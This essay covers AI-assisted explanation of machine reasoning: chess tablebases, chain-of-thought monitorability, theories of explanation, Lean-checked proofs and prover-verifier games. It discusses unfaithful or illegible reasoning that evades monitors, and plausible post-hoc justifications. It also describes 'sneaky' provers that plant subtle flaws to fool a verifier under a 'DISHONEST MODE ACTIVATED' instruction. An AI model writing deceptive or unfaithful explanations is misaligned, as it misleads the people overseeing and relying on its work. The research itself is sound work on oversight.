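# AI-assisted explanation of machine reasoning, and what makes an explanation adequate

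## Why people cannot follow some machine reasoning

AI systems now write software, make decisions, and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Much of their output is correct, but readers cannot work through much of it unaided. One proposed remedy is AI-assisted explanation, in which an AI system turns machine reasoning into something people can follow, for example by breaking a result into smaller steps.

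AI-assisted explanation involves three parties. The solver is the AI system whose answer, proof or decision needs explaining. The explainer is the AI system that turns the solver's output into something a person can follow. It may be a second model or the same model in a second role. Researchers also call it a translator, rewriter or summarizer. The checker judges the explained result, and may be a person, a weaker model (a "verifier") or a program.

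### Chess moves that are certain and unexplained

Correct results that nobody can explain existed before today's AI. Chess has had them for decades in endgame tablebases. A tablebase lists every legal position with a given small set of pieces and gives each position's outcome under perfect play and, in most formats, the number of moves needed to reach that outcome.

Programmers build these tables backwards from checkmate. The program first collects all positions in which Black is in checkmate, then those in which White can give mate at once, then those in which every Black move allows White to do so. It continues one half-move at a time until it finds no new positions, then does the same for Black's wins. The remaining positions are draws. A verification program then checks that every entry is consistent with the entries for positions one move away. For example, a position marked "mate in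 three half-moves" must have a move to one marked "mate in two". The seven-piece tables, complete since 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions. The eight-piece tables are only partly complete, and *Op1*, a subset that the free chess site Lichess has put online, already takes up 63 tebibytes.

Some of the wins in these tables are extraordinarily long. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the record for each number of pieces, kings included:

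| Pieces | Longest forced win found | Counted to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 moves | checkmate |
| 6 | 262 moves | checkmate |
| 7 | 549 moves | checkmate |
| 8 (search incomplete) | 584 moves | conversion |

"Conversion" is the point at which a capture or promotion turns the position into a different ending that is already won. Marc Bourzutschky, the physicist who found the eight-piece record, prefers counting moves to conversion because easy opening moves can inflate the distance to mate. In the 549-move position, White promotes a pawn after six moves, and the hard part begins only after that. The seven-piece record that Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced in 2006 was 517 moves to conversion, so the eighth piece has added 67 moves so far, although people had expected a win of more than a thousand.

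Two researchers found a chess win that takes 517 moves, and the Dutch writer Tim Krabbé printed all of them in his online chess diary, *An ultimate Steel King* (2006), with an exclamation mark after each move that was the only one to win. A few months earlier the same researchers had found a 330-move win with queen, bishop and knight against queen and bishop, and Krabbé called the play "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful". White's knight stays on one square from move 59 to move 135 while the other pieces circle, and later it stays still for another 54 moves. Krabbé had already written that a grandmaster understands the six-piece records no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

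People can learn some of what tablebases contain. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn worked through more than twenty of the early tables and used them to write three books that players could learn from. But those tables covered smaller endings, and a very strong player had to explain them. No such book exists for the wins that take several hundred moves.

### Is it right, why is it right, and how did the machine reach it

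A person can know exactly how a machine works and still not understand why its answer is right. Someone who looks up a move in a chess tablebase can know that the move is right, because a verification program has confirmed the entry, and how the machine found it, because the whole method of calculation can be described in a paragraph. But nobody can explain why a knight has to stand on a particular square except by listing the replies to every alternative.

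Whether an answer is right, why it is right and how a system reached it are separate questions. Suppose an AI system is asked to add the odd numbers from 1 to 99 and answers 2,500. A calculator can confirm the answer, and a drawing can show why it is right. Three dots placed around the corner of a single dot make a 2 × 2 square, five more make a 3 × 3 square, and after fifty odd numbers the square measures 50 × 50. But the system may have paired 1 with 99, 3 with 97 and so on, making 25 pairs of 100, or it may have memorized the total from a textbook. If it used one of these methods but offers the drawing as its explanation, the reader gets a sound reason to believe the answer but a false account of how the system reached it.

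Whether a reader needs to know how a machine reached its answer depends on the reader's purpose. A student who wants to sum other odd numbers needs the rule that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and doesn't need to know how the machine found it. An investigator who suspects that an AI system approved a loan on forbidden grounds needs the system's actual steps, and a justification generated afterwards would be worse than none. An engineer who needs only the number may want neither the rule nor the steps.

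Whether an answer is right depends on how the problem is stated. In tournament chess, either player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Many endgame tables ignore that rule, so a position listed as a certified win can be a draw in a tournament game.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Most of today's solvers are language models, and unlike with a tablebase program, nobody wrote down the method they follow. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). To answer a question, it predicts one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

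In a transformer, the usual design, each run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it has to write something. The text so far then serves as working memory for the next run, so a model can solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought, at length before giving its final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that puts a mathematical bound on how much step-by-step computation a transformer can do without writing it down.

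Developers improve this reasoning through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In its simplest form they give the model a problem for which they hold a ground-truth label, meaning an answer already known to be correct. The model writes some reasoning *z* and ends in an answer *a*. A program compares *a* with the label *a*\* and computes the reward:

*r* = 1 if *a* = *a*\*, and *r* = 0 otherwise.

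Training then shifts the weights to make rewarded texts more probable. The reward formula does not include the reasoning *z*, which affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. Useful reasoning therefore tends to be reinforced, but a text with a false step or a private abbreviation gets the same reward as a clean one whenever the answer matches. The basic rule does not reward readability, though developers can add rewards for it and for other qualities.

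*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that even in school arithmetic, correct answers often come with invalid written reasoning, and more often on harder problems. The experiment involved no monitor or adversary, so the model had nobody to deceive. Checking only the final answer would miss the invalid reasoning, and anyone who studied that reasoning to learn the method would learn a mistake.

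Labels are also limited because nobody knows the answer to an open problem in advance, and when the task is to write a proof, the answer is the argument itself. A person or a machine then has to judge the solution on its merits, which is difficult when the solution is hard to follow.

### Four sources of opacity

People may be unable to follow machine reasoning because it is too long, uses unfamiliar concepts, is oddly worded, or was never written down. These problems often occur together, but an explainer has to handle each one differently.

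**Length.** In 2016 a computer proved that however the whole numbers are coloured red or blue, some three of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up 200 terabytes. Each step is trivial, but there are too many to read in a lifetime. Written reasoning is far shorter, but it can still be long-winded. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts repetition and backtracking as well as length, because a reader has to follow an approach, learn that the model abandoned it, and work out which earlier results still stand. An explainer can cut the abandoned approaches, but it can do much less with a proof that needs all of its billions of steps.

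People may be unable to follow machine reasoning because they lack the concepts to describe it. In Krabbé's diary, a knight waits for 76 moves, and a player can replay every move and still have no name for what the knight is doing. Good concepts also make arguments shorter. Emanuel Lasker needed 98 pages in 1905 to prove a theorem in algebra that modern textbooks prove in less than one, and Heisuke Hironaka's 216-page proof of the resolution of singularities from 1964 now takes ten or twenty. Both proofs became shorter because later mathematicians found better ideas for expressing them. Nobody knows whether the 549-move mate has a similarly short version. If it doesn't, the list of moves is all there is to understand, and a fluent explanation of the "plan" behind it would be made up.

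Some machine reasoning is written down, but in wording too compressed or odd for readers to follow fully. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes written reasoning that drifts away from standard English and uses words in ways no human reader would expect. It points to an OpenAI report on misbehaving AI agents. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have understood little of the originals. Of the four difficulties, this one looks the most suited to translation, but it also makes readers depend most on the translator's honesty, because they cannot check the translation against the original themselves.

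**Some reasoning is never written down.** Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. It still writes out reasoning on other tasks, but readers can no longer assume that the text includes all the reasoning that mattered. Researchers have also built experimental models that reason entirely in internal states, which are strings of numbers, instead of ordinary language.

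A reader who cannot follow a piece of machine reasoning may not know whether the wording is odd or some of the reasoning is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores written reasoning separately for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes all the reasoning needed for the answer). A text in a language other than the user's can score zero on legibility and full marks on coverage, and an explainer can fix that by translating. When a step is missing, the explainer has to supply one of its own. The new step may well be valid and may show why the answer is right, but it carries no information about what the solver did.

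### Checking a proof without understanding it

In mathematics, a program can establish whether a result is right even when no person understands why. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is software that lets a person or an AI system write a proof in a formal language strict enough for a computer to check each inference. Lean's users rarely write out every inference. They write short commands, called tactics, to do things like simplify an expression or split a problem into cases, and Lean expands these into a proof that states every step. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, then accepts the full proof only if every step obeys the rules of the logic.

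This design requires people to trust very little. The tactics may contain bugs, and no one may be able to reconstruct how the AI system chose them, but a bad proof still fails if the kernel is sound. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top expresses the theorem they had in mind, much as a chess player has to know whether a tablebase applies the fifty-move rule. If it does, a formal proof that passes the kernel is about as certain as mathematics gets, but it can be as hard to learn from as a 549-move mate.

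A proof assistant's kernel can check a formal proof mechanically, but an explanation in ordinary language is usually checked by a person or a weaker model, and either can accept a bad argument that reads well. Researchers have therefore had to devise tests for explanations themselves. Even when a formal proof guarantees that a theorem is true, the English explanation of it can contain a mistake.

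People hope that an AI system able to find a result can also explain it, so that they can still understand the mathematics, software and decisions they rely on, even when they could not have produced them. But the system might tell a convincing story instead. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the commitments of AI agents auditable, describes how a model can write a plausible chain of steps because such words and steps commonly appear together in its training text, whether or not those steps led to the answer.

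## What an explanation must do to be adequate

Distinguishing a good explanation from a merely convincing one requires a standard, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what makes something an explanation. Most of them had physics in mind, but anyone who builds an AI explainer has to take a position on the same question.

### Laws, patterns, what-ifs and questions

Suppose a bank's AI system turns down a loan application, and an explainer has to tell the applicant why. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that explaining a fact means deducing it from true general laws and particular circumstances. The explainer would state the bank's rule (no loans to people whose debts exceed 40% of their income) and the applicant's figure (45%), and the refusal would follow from these.

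But some sound deductions don't explain their conclusions. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and the calculation explains the shadow's length. We can also calculate the pole's height from its shadow and the sun's angle, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. Defining explanation as deduction from general truths helps even less in mathematics, where every valid proof is such a deduction. The definition therefore can't distinguish proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that don't.

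In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher proposed that we explain by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many facts. On this view, the applicant would need to see the refusal as one case of a pattern that also covers the bank's other decisions. A separate story for every applicant would explain little, even if each led to the right outcome.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, turns a similar idea into something a computer could measure. In the 1980s Letovsky wrote software that looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a short reference to a library. Applied to mathematics, the same approach measures the length of a proof without counting the definitions and theorems in the reader's library. A machine's proof can be needlessly long because it uses an idea fifty times without naming it. The measure's weakness is that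 it works only if the reader knows what is in the library, since a proof that cites a single obscure theorem may be very short but useless to almost everyone.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward tied explanation to what-if questions. A good explanation identifies the factors that would have changed the outcome if someone had altered them. This accounts for the flagpole case, because making the pole taller lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't make the pole taller. It also lets the applicant test an explanation. If the explanation is that the debts caused the rejection, the system should approve an otherwise identical application with lower debts. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

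Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different questions. "Why did the bank refuse me?" may mean "why me rather than my neighbour?" or "why refuse me outright rather than offer a smaller loan?" An explainer has to find out which contrast the person has in mind and what kind of reason would be relevant. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had set no limits on relevance, so an appeal to the stars could count as a perfectly good explanation for someone who believes in astrology. The objection matters more now that people can ask a system trained to please them, because a system that offers whatever reasons its users find relevant may satisfy them without informing them.

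### Proofs that explain and proofs that only convince

What-if questions are awkward in mathematics, because nobody can intervene to make 7 an even number. But mathematicians still distinguish proofs that show why a theorem holds from proofs that only show that it holds.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that goes back to Diophantus. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are both sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 8² + 1². This always happens, and one proof is a line of algebra:

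(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

Multiplying out both sides shows that they agree, but the right-hand side seems to come from nowhere. The other proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is a square root of −1. The norm of such a number is *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product equals the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares. Avigad reports that this proof gives even experts a warm feeling.

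In *Mathematical Explanation*, Mark Steiner (1978) proposed that an explanatory proof visibly depends on a property that characterizes something in the theorem, so that a reader can substitute a related object and see how the result changes. The proof by norms fits this account well. If we replace *i* with a square root of −2, the norm becomes *a*² + 2*b*², and the same argument shows that the product of two numbers of that form also has that form.

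Marc Lange (2014) argues in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* that a proof explains a theorem when it traces the feature that strikes people about the result, such as a symmetry, to a similar feature of the problem. For example, if a polynomial has real coefficients, its non-real solutions come in pairs, *a* + *bi* and *a* − *bi*. A calculation can confirm this, but the pairing still looks like a coincidence until the reader notices that *i* and −*i* play exactly the same role in arithmetic, so whatever holds for one must hold for the other. An AI explainer that followed this account would need information about what its reader found surprising, which a finished proof does not contain.

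### Understanding as ability

Poincaré observed in 1908 that checking every inference is not enough for most mathematicians, who also want to know "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". Mathematicians later argued for years about a proof that relied on a huge computer calculation. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston suggested that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they still wanted to understand it. He judged mathematical work by whether it helps people think about mathematics more clearly and effectively.

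Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who says a student understands complex analysis will, if pressed, list the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply correctly. Understanding a proof likewise includes being able to justify each step and to find that proof and others like it. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris instead describe understanding a proof as seeing the plan behind it and being able to reconstruct that plan. An essay in Boston Review jokes that no two philosophers in this field agree on what understanding is. The disagreement matters less for testing an explainer, because an examiner can test whether a reader can reconstruct a plan, just as they can test the abilities Avigad describes.

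People judge their own understanding badly, so asking readers whether they understood is unreliable, though it would be much easier. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) had students rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students' ratings fell after they wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent when people judged their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as recipes.

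One reason they suggested is that a person looking at a device can work out some of its mechanism on the spot and mistake this for something they already knew. An explanation on a screen may mislead in the same way, since the reader can always look up the missing link. The experiments did not involve AI explanations, so this is an extrapolation, but it is still a good reason to take away the text and set the reader a problem before believing that an explanation worked.

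### Six tests

Researchers can turn these ideas into tests, six of which cover most of what people ask of an AI explanation. Each checks something different about whether an answer is right, why it is right, or how the system reached it.

| Test | What it requires | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | A weaker checker accepts correct solutions and cannot be fooled by incorrect ones | Is it right? |
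| Coverage | No step needed to reach the conclusion is missing | Is it right? Partly, why? |
| Step validity | Each step follows from what came before it | Is it right? |
| Process faithfulness | The explanation reports what actually led the solver to its answer | How did the system reach it? |
| Simulatability | A reader can predict what the system will do on new inputs | How does the system behave? |
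| Transfer | A reader can use what was explained on new problems, without the AI | Why is it right? |

Checkability is a property of the whole process of producing and judging solutions, so researchers cannot establish it from a single text. A checker that accepts one good proof may accept everything. To measure checkability, researchers have to test the checker on many correct solutions and on wrong ones written to persuade.

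In a formal proof, coverage and step validity are equivalent. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. Each statement *A*ᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, *A*ⱼ and "*A*ⱼ implies *A*ᵢ". Deleting a line that a later one needs therefore makes the later line invalid. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article in this form. Ordinary proofs leave gaps for readers to fill, so an explanation in English can consist entirely of valid steps and still leave its reader unable to follow it.

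How much an explanation can leave out depends on who reads it. Euclid's proof that an outside angle of a triangle is larger than either of the opposite inside angles treats it as obvious, at one step, that an angle is larger than another angle inside it. Avigad notes that none of Euclid's axioms or earlier propositions justifies this step. Readers have reliably taken it from the diagram for two thousand years, but a computer without the diagram would find a gap in the proof.

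A certificate for a theorem also provides little information about any particular explanation of it. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, illustrate this with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. It supposes that *N* is the largest prime, multiplies all the numbers up to *N*, adds one to get *M*, observes that no number from 2 to *N* divides *M*, and concludes that *M* is prime. That last step is invalid as stated, since *N* = 5 gives *M* = 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean can still certify the theorem. DeDeo and Duede therefore require that the formal statement adequately represent the theorem, and that the formal steps track the written ones, before a formal proof can support a written one.

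Simulatability and transfer both put questions to a reader, but they mark the answers differently. For a new input *x*, let *s*(*x*) be the system's answer and *c*(*x*) the correct one. Then:

simulatability = the share of new inputs on which the reader predicts *s*(*x*);

transfer = the share of new problems on which the reader, working alone, finds *c*(*x*).

In both cases, researchers need a comparison group that never saw the explanation, or they will credit the explanation with what readers already knew. Simulatability is also most informative about systems that are sometimes wrong. If a system never makes a mistake, its answer *s*(*x*) is always the correct answer *c*(*x*), so a good mathematician can predict every answer of a perfect solver without knowing how it works.

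Process faithfulness is the hardest of the six to measure, because nobody can yet read a model's internal calculations as a line of reasoning. People disagree about whether an explanation needs it.

### A rubric for legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by four Google DeepMind researchers, presents a rubric that avoids that difficulty by scoring legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. Legibility ranges from unintelligible to easy to follow throughout, and coverage ranges from none of the necessary steps to all of them.

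The researchers illustrate the scores with a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. A text that names the Pythagorean theorem and works through √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5 gets full marks on both scales. The same calculation without the theorem's name gets 3 for coverage, and a text with only "√25 = 5" gets 2 for coverage. A text about seeing clouds in the shapes of the numbers gets 2 on both scales.

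Another example shows that the rubric does not assess whether the reasoning steps are valid. The text contains a correct calculation of the answer, 5, followed by a claim that this is wrong and a second calculation that uses a nonexistent "Newton's law of triangles" to get 2.92. The final answer is still 5, and the text scores 4 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to know whether someone watching for misbehaviour could see the necessary reasoning. A high score is therefore no evidence that the steps are valid, and the invalid reasoning that often accompanies correct answers in school arithmetic could get full marks.

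To test real models, the researchers used difficult questions, on the grounds that a model can answer easy ones without relying on what it writes. They kept only the correct answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's own models, score the reasoning behind them. As percentages of the maximum, the averages were:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81 | 99.38 |
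| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94 | 97.89 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71 | 96.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20 | 98.14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33 | 95.27 |

These scores are very high, and a second model gave similar ones, though it scored Qwen3's legibility lower, at 93.61. When the researchers deliberately damaged good texts, for example by encoding them or deleting an important step, the scores dropped, as they should. Where the real texts lost marks, the reasons were often circular reasoning, missing derivations or concealed guesses.

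The researchers report no scores from human readers for these results. A language model judged what a person could follow, and the researchers acknowledge that a capable rater may skip over steps that a person would need. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The scores can help a developer notice when a new model is harder to read than the last one, but they are weak evidence that a person could follow a model's solution to a hard physics problem.

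### One sum, three explanations

Consider three ways of explaining the rule that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

- **A thousand cases.** A program adds the first *n* odd numbers for every *n* from 1 to 1,000 and gets *n*² each time.
- **Induction.** The claim holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1². If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². So the claim holds for every *n*.
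- **Nested squares.** In the drawing of dots described earlier, each odd number adds an L-shaped border to a square. The border that completes a square of side *m* has *m* dots along each of its two arms and shares one dot at the corner, so it has 2*m* − 1 dots.

A checker can confirm all thousand cases and still be wrong about the next one. The formula *n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − 1,000) also gives *n*² for every *n* up to 1,000, because one of the bracketed factors is always zero, but at 1,001 it gives a far larger number. So the step from a thousand cases to all of them is invalid, and this version fails on checkability. The gap in coverage is small, though. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is given by a quadratic formula in *n*, and two quadratic formulas that agree at three points agree everywhere. Once the explanation includes that fact, three of the thousand cases are enough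 for a complete proof.

The induction meets the criteria of checkability, coverage and step validity for anyone who knows how induction works, but the reader has to be given *n*² before it can start. Lange argued in 2009 that such proofs generally don't explain, because one could just as well start at *n* = 5 and work up and down. If the usual proof explains, the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5, and if the other proof explains, the case of 5 helps to explain the case of 1. The two cases cannot explain each other, and Lange saw no reason to favour either proof. Alan Baker replied that the proofs are not equally good, since starting at 1 is simpler and more natural.

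The picture passes the same three tests if it includes the sentence about the border. Without that sentence, it only shows a handful of cases as a drawing instead of a calculation.

Process faithfulness depends on what the solver did, so it can't be judged from the three explanations alone. Suppose the solver was a lookup table with a thousand entries that answers zero for anything larger. Then the thousand-case version describes the machine most accurately. It is also the best for simulatability, because its reader has some reason to expect the solver to fail at 1,001, while a reader of the picture will confidently predict 1,002,001.

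We can test transfer by asking the reader for the sum of the odd numbers from 2*k* + 1 to 2*n* − 1, which is *n*² − *k*². A reader who has the picture can cut a *k* × *k* square out of the corner of the *n* × *n* square, and the remaining borders represent the numbers to be added. For 7 + 9 + 11, *k* is 3 and *n* is 6, so the sum is 36 − 9 = 27.

The other two versions technically also give the reader enough information, since anyone who believes the formula can subtract one total from another. But nothing in the induction points the reader to that step, and anyone writing a new induction must guess the answer first. A reader of the thousand cases can subtract entries but may end up looking for a pattern in the results.

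A better test would be a problem that the formula alone does not solve, such as finding numbers that add up to cubes. Someone who understood the picture might wrap shells around a cube and find 1, 7, 19 and 37. The induction might lead to the same numbers if its reader saw that it relies on the difference between neighbouring squares and tried the same with cubes. The picture is probably better for most people, but only a trial with readers could confirm this, because how well people can apply a proof to a new problem also depends on what they notice in it.

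### Results that nobody understands

The argument over whether people have to be able to follow a proof began with the four-colour theorem, which also interested Thurston. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, argued that a proof in the traditional sense must be surveyable, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. He concluded that accepting the theorem required changing the meaning of "proof" and letting something like an experiment into mathematics.

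Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon's early proofs are brilliant, and everyone can follow them. His later proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, but he has always been right, so the Martians begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had much the same logical form. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check proofs, and that a new way of checking does not change what a proof is.

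The story fits a language model better than it fits the program of 1976, whose workings people could inspect. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that people can gain mathematical knowledge from an opaque machine without relying on observation or experiment if its output is examined by a proof-checker that automates human methods of checking. This holds even when the proof is too long to survey. The Martians would then need to trust the checker instead of Simon.

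Eamon Duede, who co-wrote that paper, is now also a prominent critic of calling such results proofs in the full sense. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede respond that proofs are special because they give people reasons that do not rest on anyone's testimony, since a mathematician can in principle check a proof alone. For most of history this required proofs to be intelligible and shareable, and De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of machine formalizations may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof.

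Explanation can instead come after verification. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct within a day, and said they looked forward to work that would explain the proof's ideas. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts reliability first, with good reason. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, and after years of work a panel of referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. The formal proof that removed the doubt took about twenty person-years.

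Human-readable proofs still fail because of ordinary mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. According to the post, people must also run several tests on AI-generated code before relying on it.

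Those who would count the Riemann hypothesis as proved if a machine had checked the proof have the better argument. Anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the check, using any of several checkers written by different people, so the evidence would be much stronger than an authority's word. It would be odd to tell someone who needs the result that it is still open. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a mathematician who repeats the check learns nothing about the ideas. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) goes further and argues that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what proofs should do in mathematical practice.

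A readable paper does not guarantee that its author understands it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) considers two identical hypothetical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely generated by it. Mathematicians used to presume that whoever wrote a paper had thought it through, but the text alone no longer supports that presumption. Someone may still have studied the generated paper and understood it deeply, but a reader cannot tell from the text.

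Understanding also comes in degrees. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were and placed the Riemann proof last.

How thoroughly a result needs to be explained depends on what people want it for. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* distinguishes two uses of a proof, convincing people that a claim is valid and helping them understand it, and notes that some claims interest people only as tools. A theorem can be useful as a tool and also be something people want to understand. For example, mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a machine-checked proof of the hypothesis would be enough to remove that assumption. But number theorists who hope a proof will teach them something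 new about the primes would have to wait until a person or an AI system explained it.

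## Training models to write solutions a weaker checker can verify

Developers can train a solver to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify, instead of finding someone to explain each solution afterward. The best-known method is the prover-verifier game, in which the solver is a strong, untrusted model called the prover, and a weaker model called the verifier judges what it writes. Researchers train the two against each other, hoping that people will also be able to check text that a weak model can check reliably.

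### Learning to prove and to check

The game borrows from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier may be able to check a proof it could not have found. A good system is complete, meaning some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

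Computer scientists usually design the verifier by hand. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let neural networks learn to be both the prover and the verifier. They rewarded the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that was correct. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

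In one experiment, each image was a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a plus sign, and the verifier had to determine whether the plus was blue. It could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the position of whatever looked most like one. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The frozen verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted all of them, presumably because it had learned to rely on the prover's message instead of checking the image.

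The outcome of the game depends on the order of moves. If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information in them to reject false claims. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its rule, it can pick a rule that gives the right answer to that problem and ignores the prover. The game works best when the verifier commits to a rule before seeing the problem and the prover then looks for weaknesses in that rule. In the setting that Anil and colleagues analyse, the stable outcomes of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones.

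### Definitions for written solutions

Three years later, a team at OpenAI applied the game to language models that write solutions to mathematics problems. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines checkability as follows. Let *x* be a problem and *z* a written solution that ends in an answer. Let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 for "wrong" to 1 for "right". The prover *π* turns each problem *x* into a solution *π*(*x*).

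- Completeness: for every *x*, correct(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover *π*′ from the same family of models and every *x*, if correct(*x*, *π*′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *π*′(*x*)) = 0.

In words, the prover solves every problem, the verifier accepts each of its solutions, and no similar model can get the verifier to accept a wrong one. This last condition, soundness, covers only provers from the same family, so a stronger model might still get a wrong solution accepted.

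Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness confuses checkability with correctness. They require only that if correct(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1, then *v*(*x*, *π*(*x*)) = 1. A model that solves 60% of its problems could then be perfectly checkable if the verifier accepts exactly its correct solutions. This definition is more useful because people want to check a model's work precisely when it makes mistakes.

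Like the simple reward described earlier, both definitions classify a solution only by its final answer, so the game doesn't directly reward valid steps. Training even penalizes a verifier for rejecting a solution in which two mistakes cancel out to give the right answer. Any improvement in the steps has to come from training the verifier to tell good solutions from bad ones.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

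A verifier trained only on a model's honest mistakes may be easy to fool with deliberate ones. Kirchner and colleagues therefore had one language model play two roles, depending on its instructions. They rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that did so when it played the "sneaky" role. The sneaky instructions included the phrase "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED" and asked for a subtle flaw that would change the answer.

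In the theory, the reward *r*(*v*, *q*) depends on the verifier's score *v* and on whether the solution fits the role (*q* = 1) or not (*q* = 0). It has to meet two conditions:

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all scores *v*₁ and *v*₂;

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂.

Fitting the role thus always comes first, and among solutions that fit it, the more convincing one earns more.

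The reward that worked best in practice broke the first condition. The researchers generated several solutions to a problem and subtracted the average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below average got a reward of −1. One that scored 0.5 above average got 0.5 if it fitted the role and −0.5 if it didn't. A correct but unconvincing solution from the helpful prover could therefore get a lower reward than an incorrect, convincing one.

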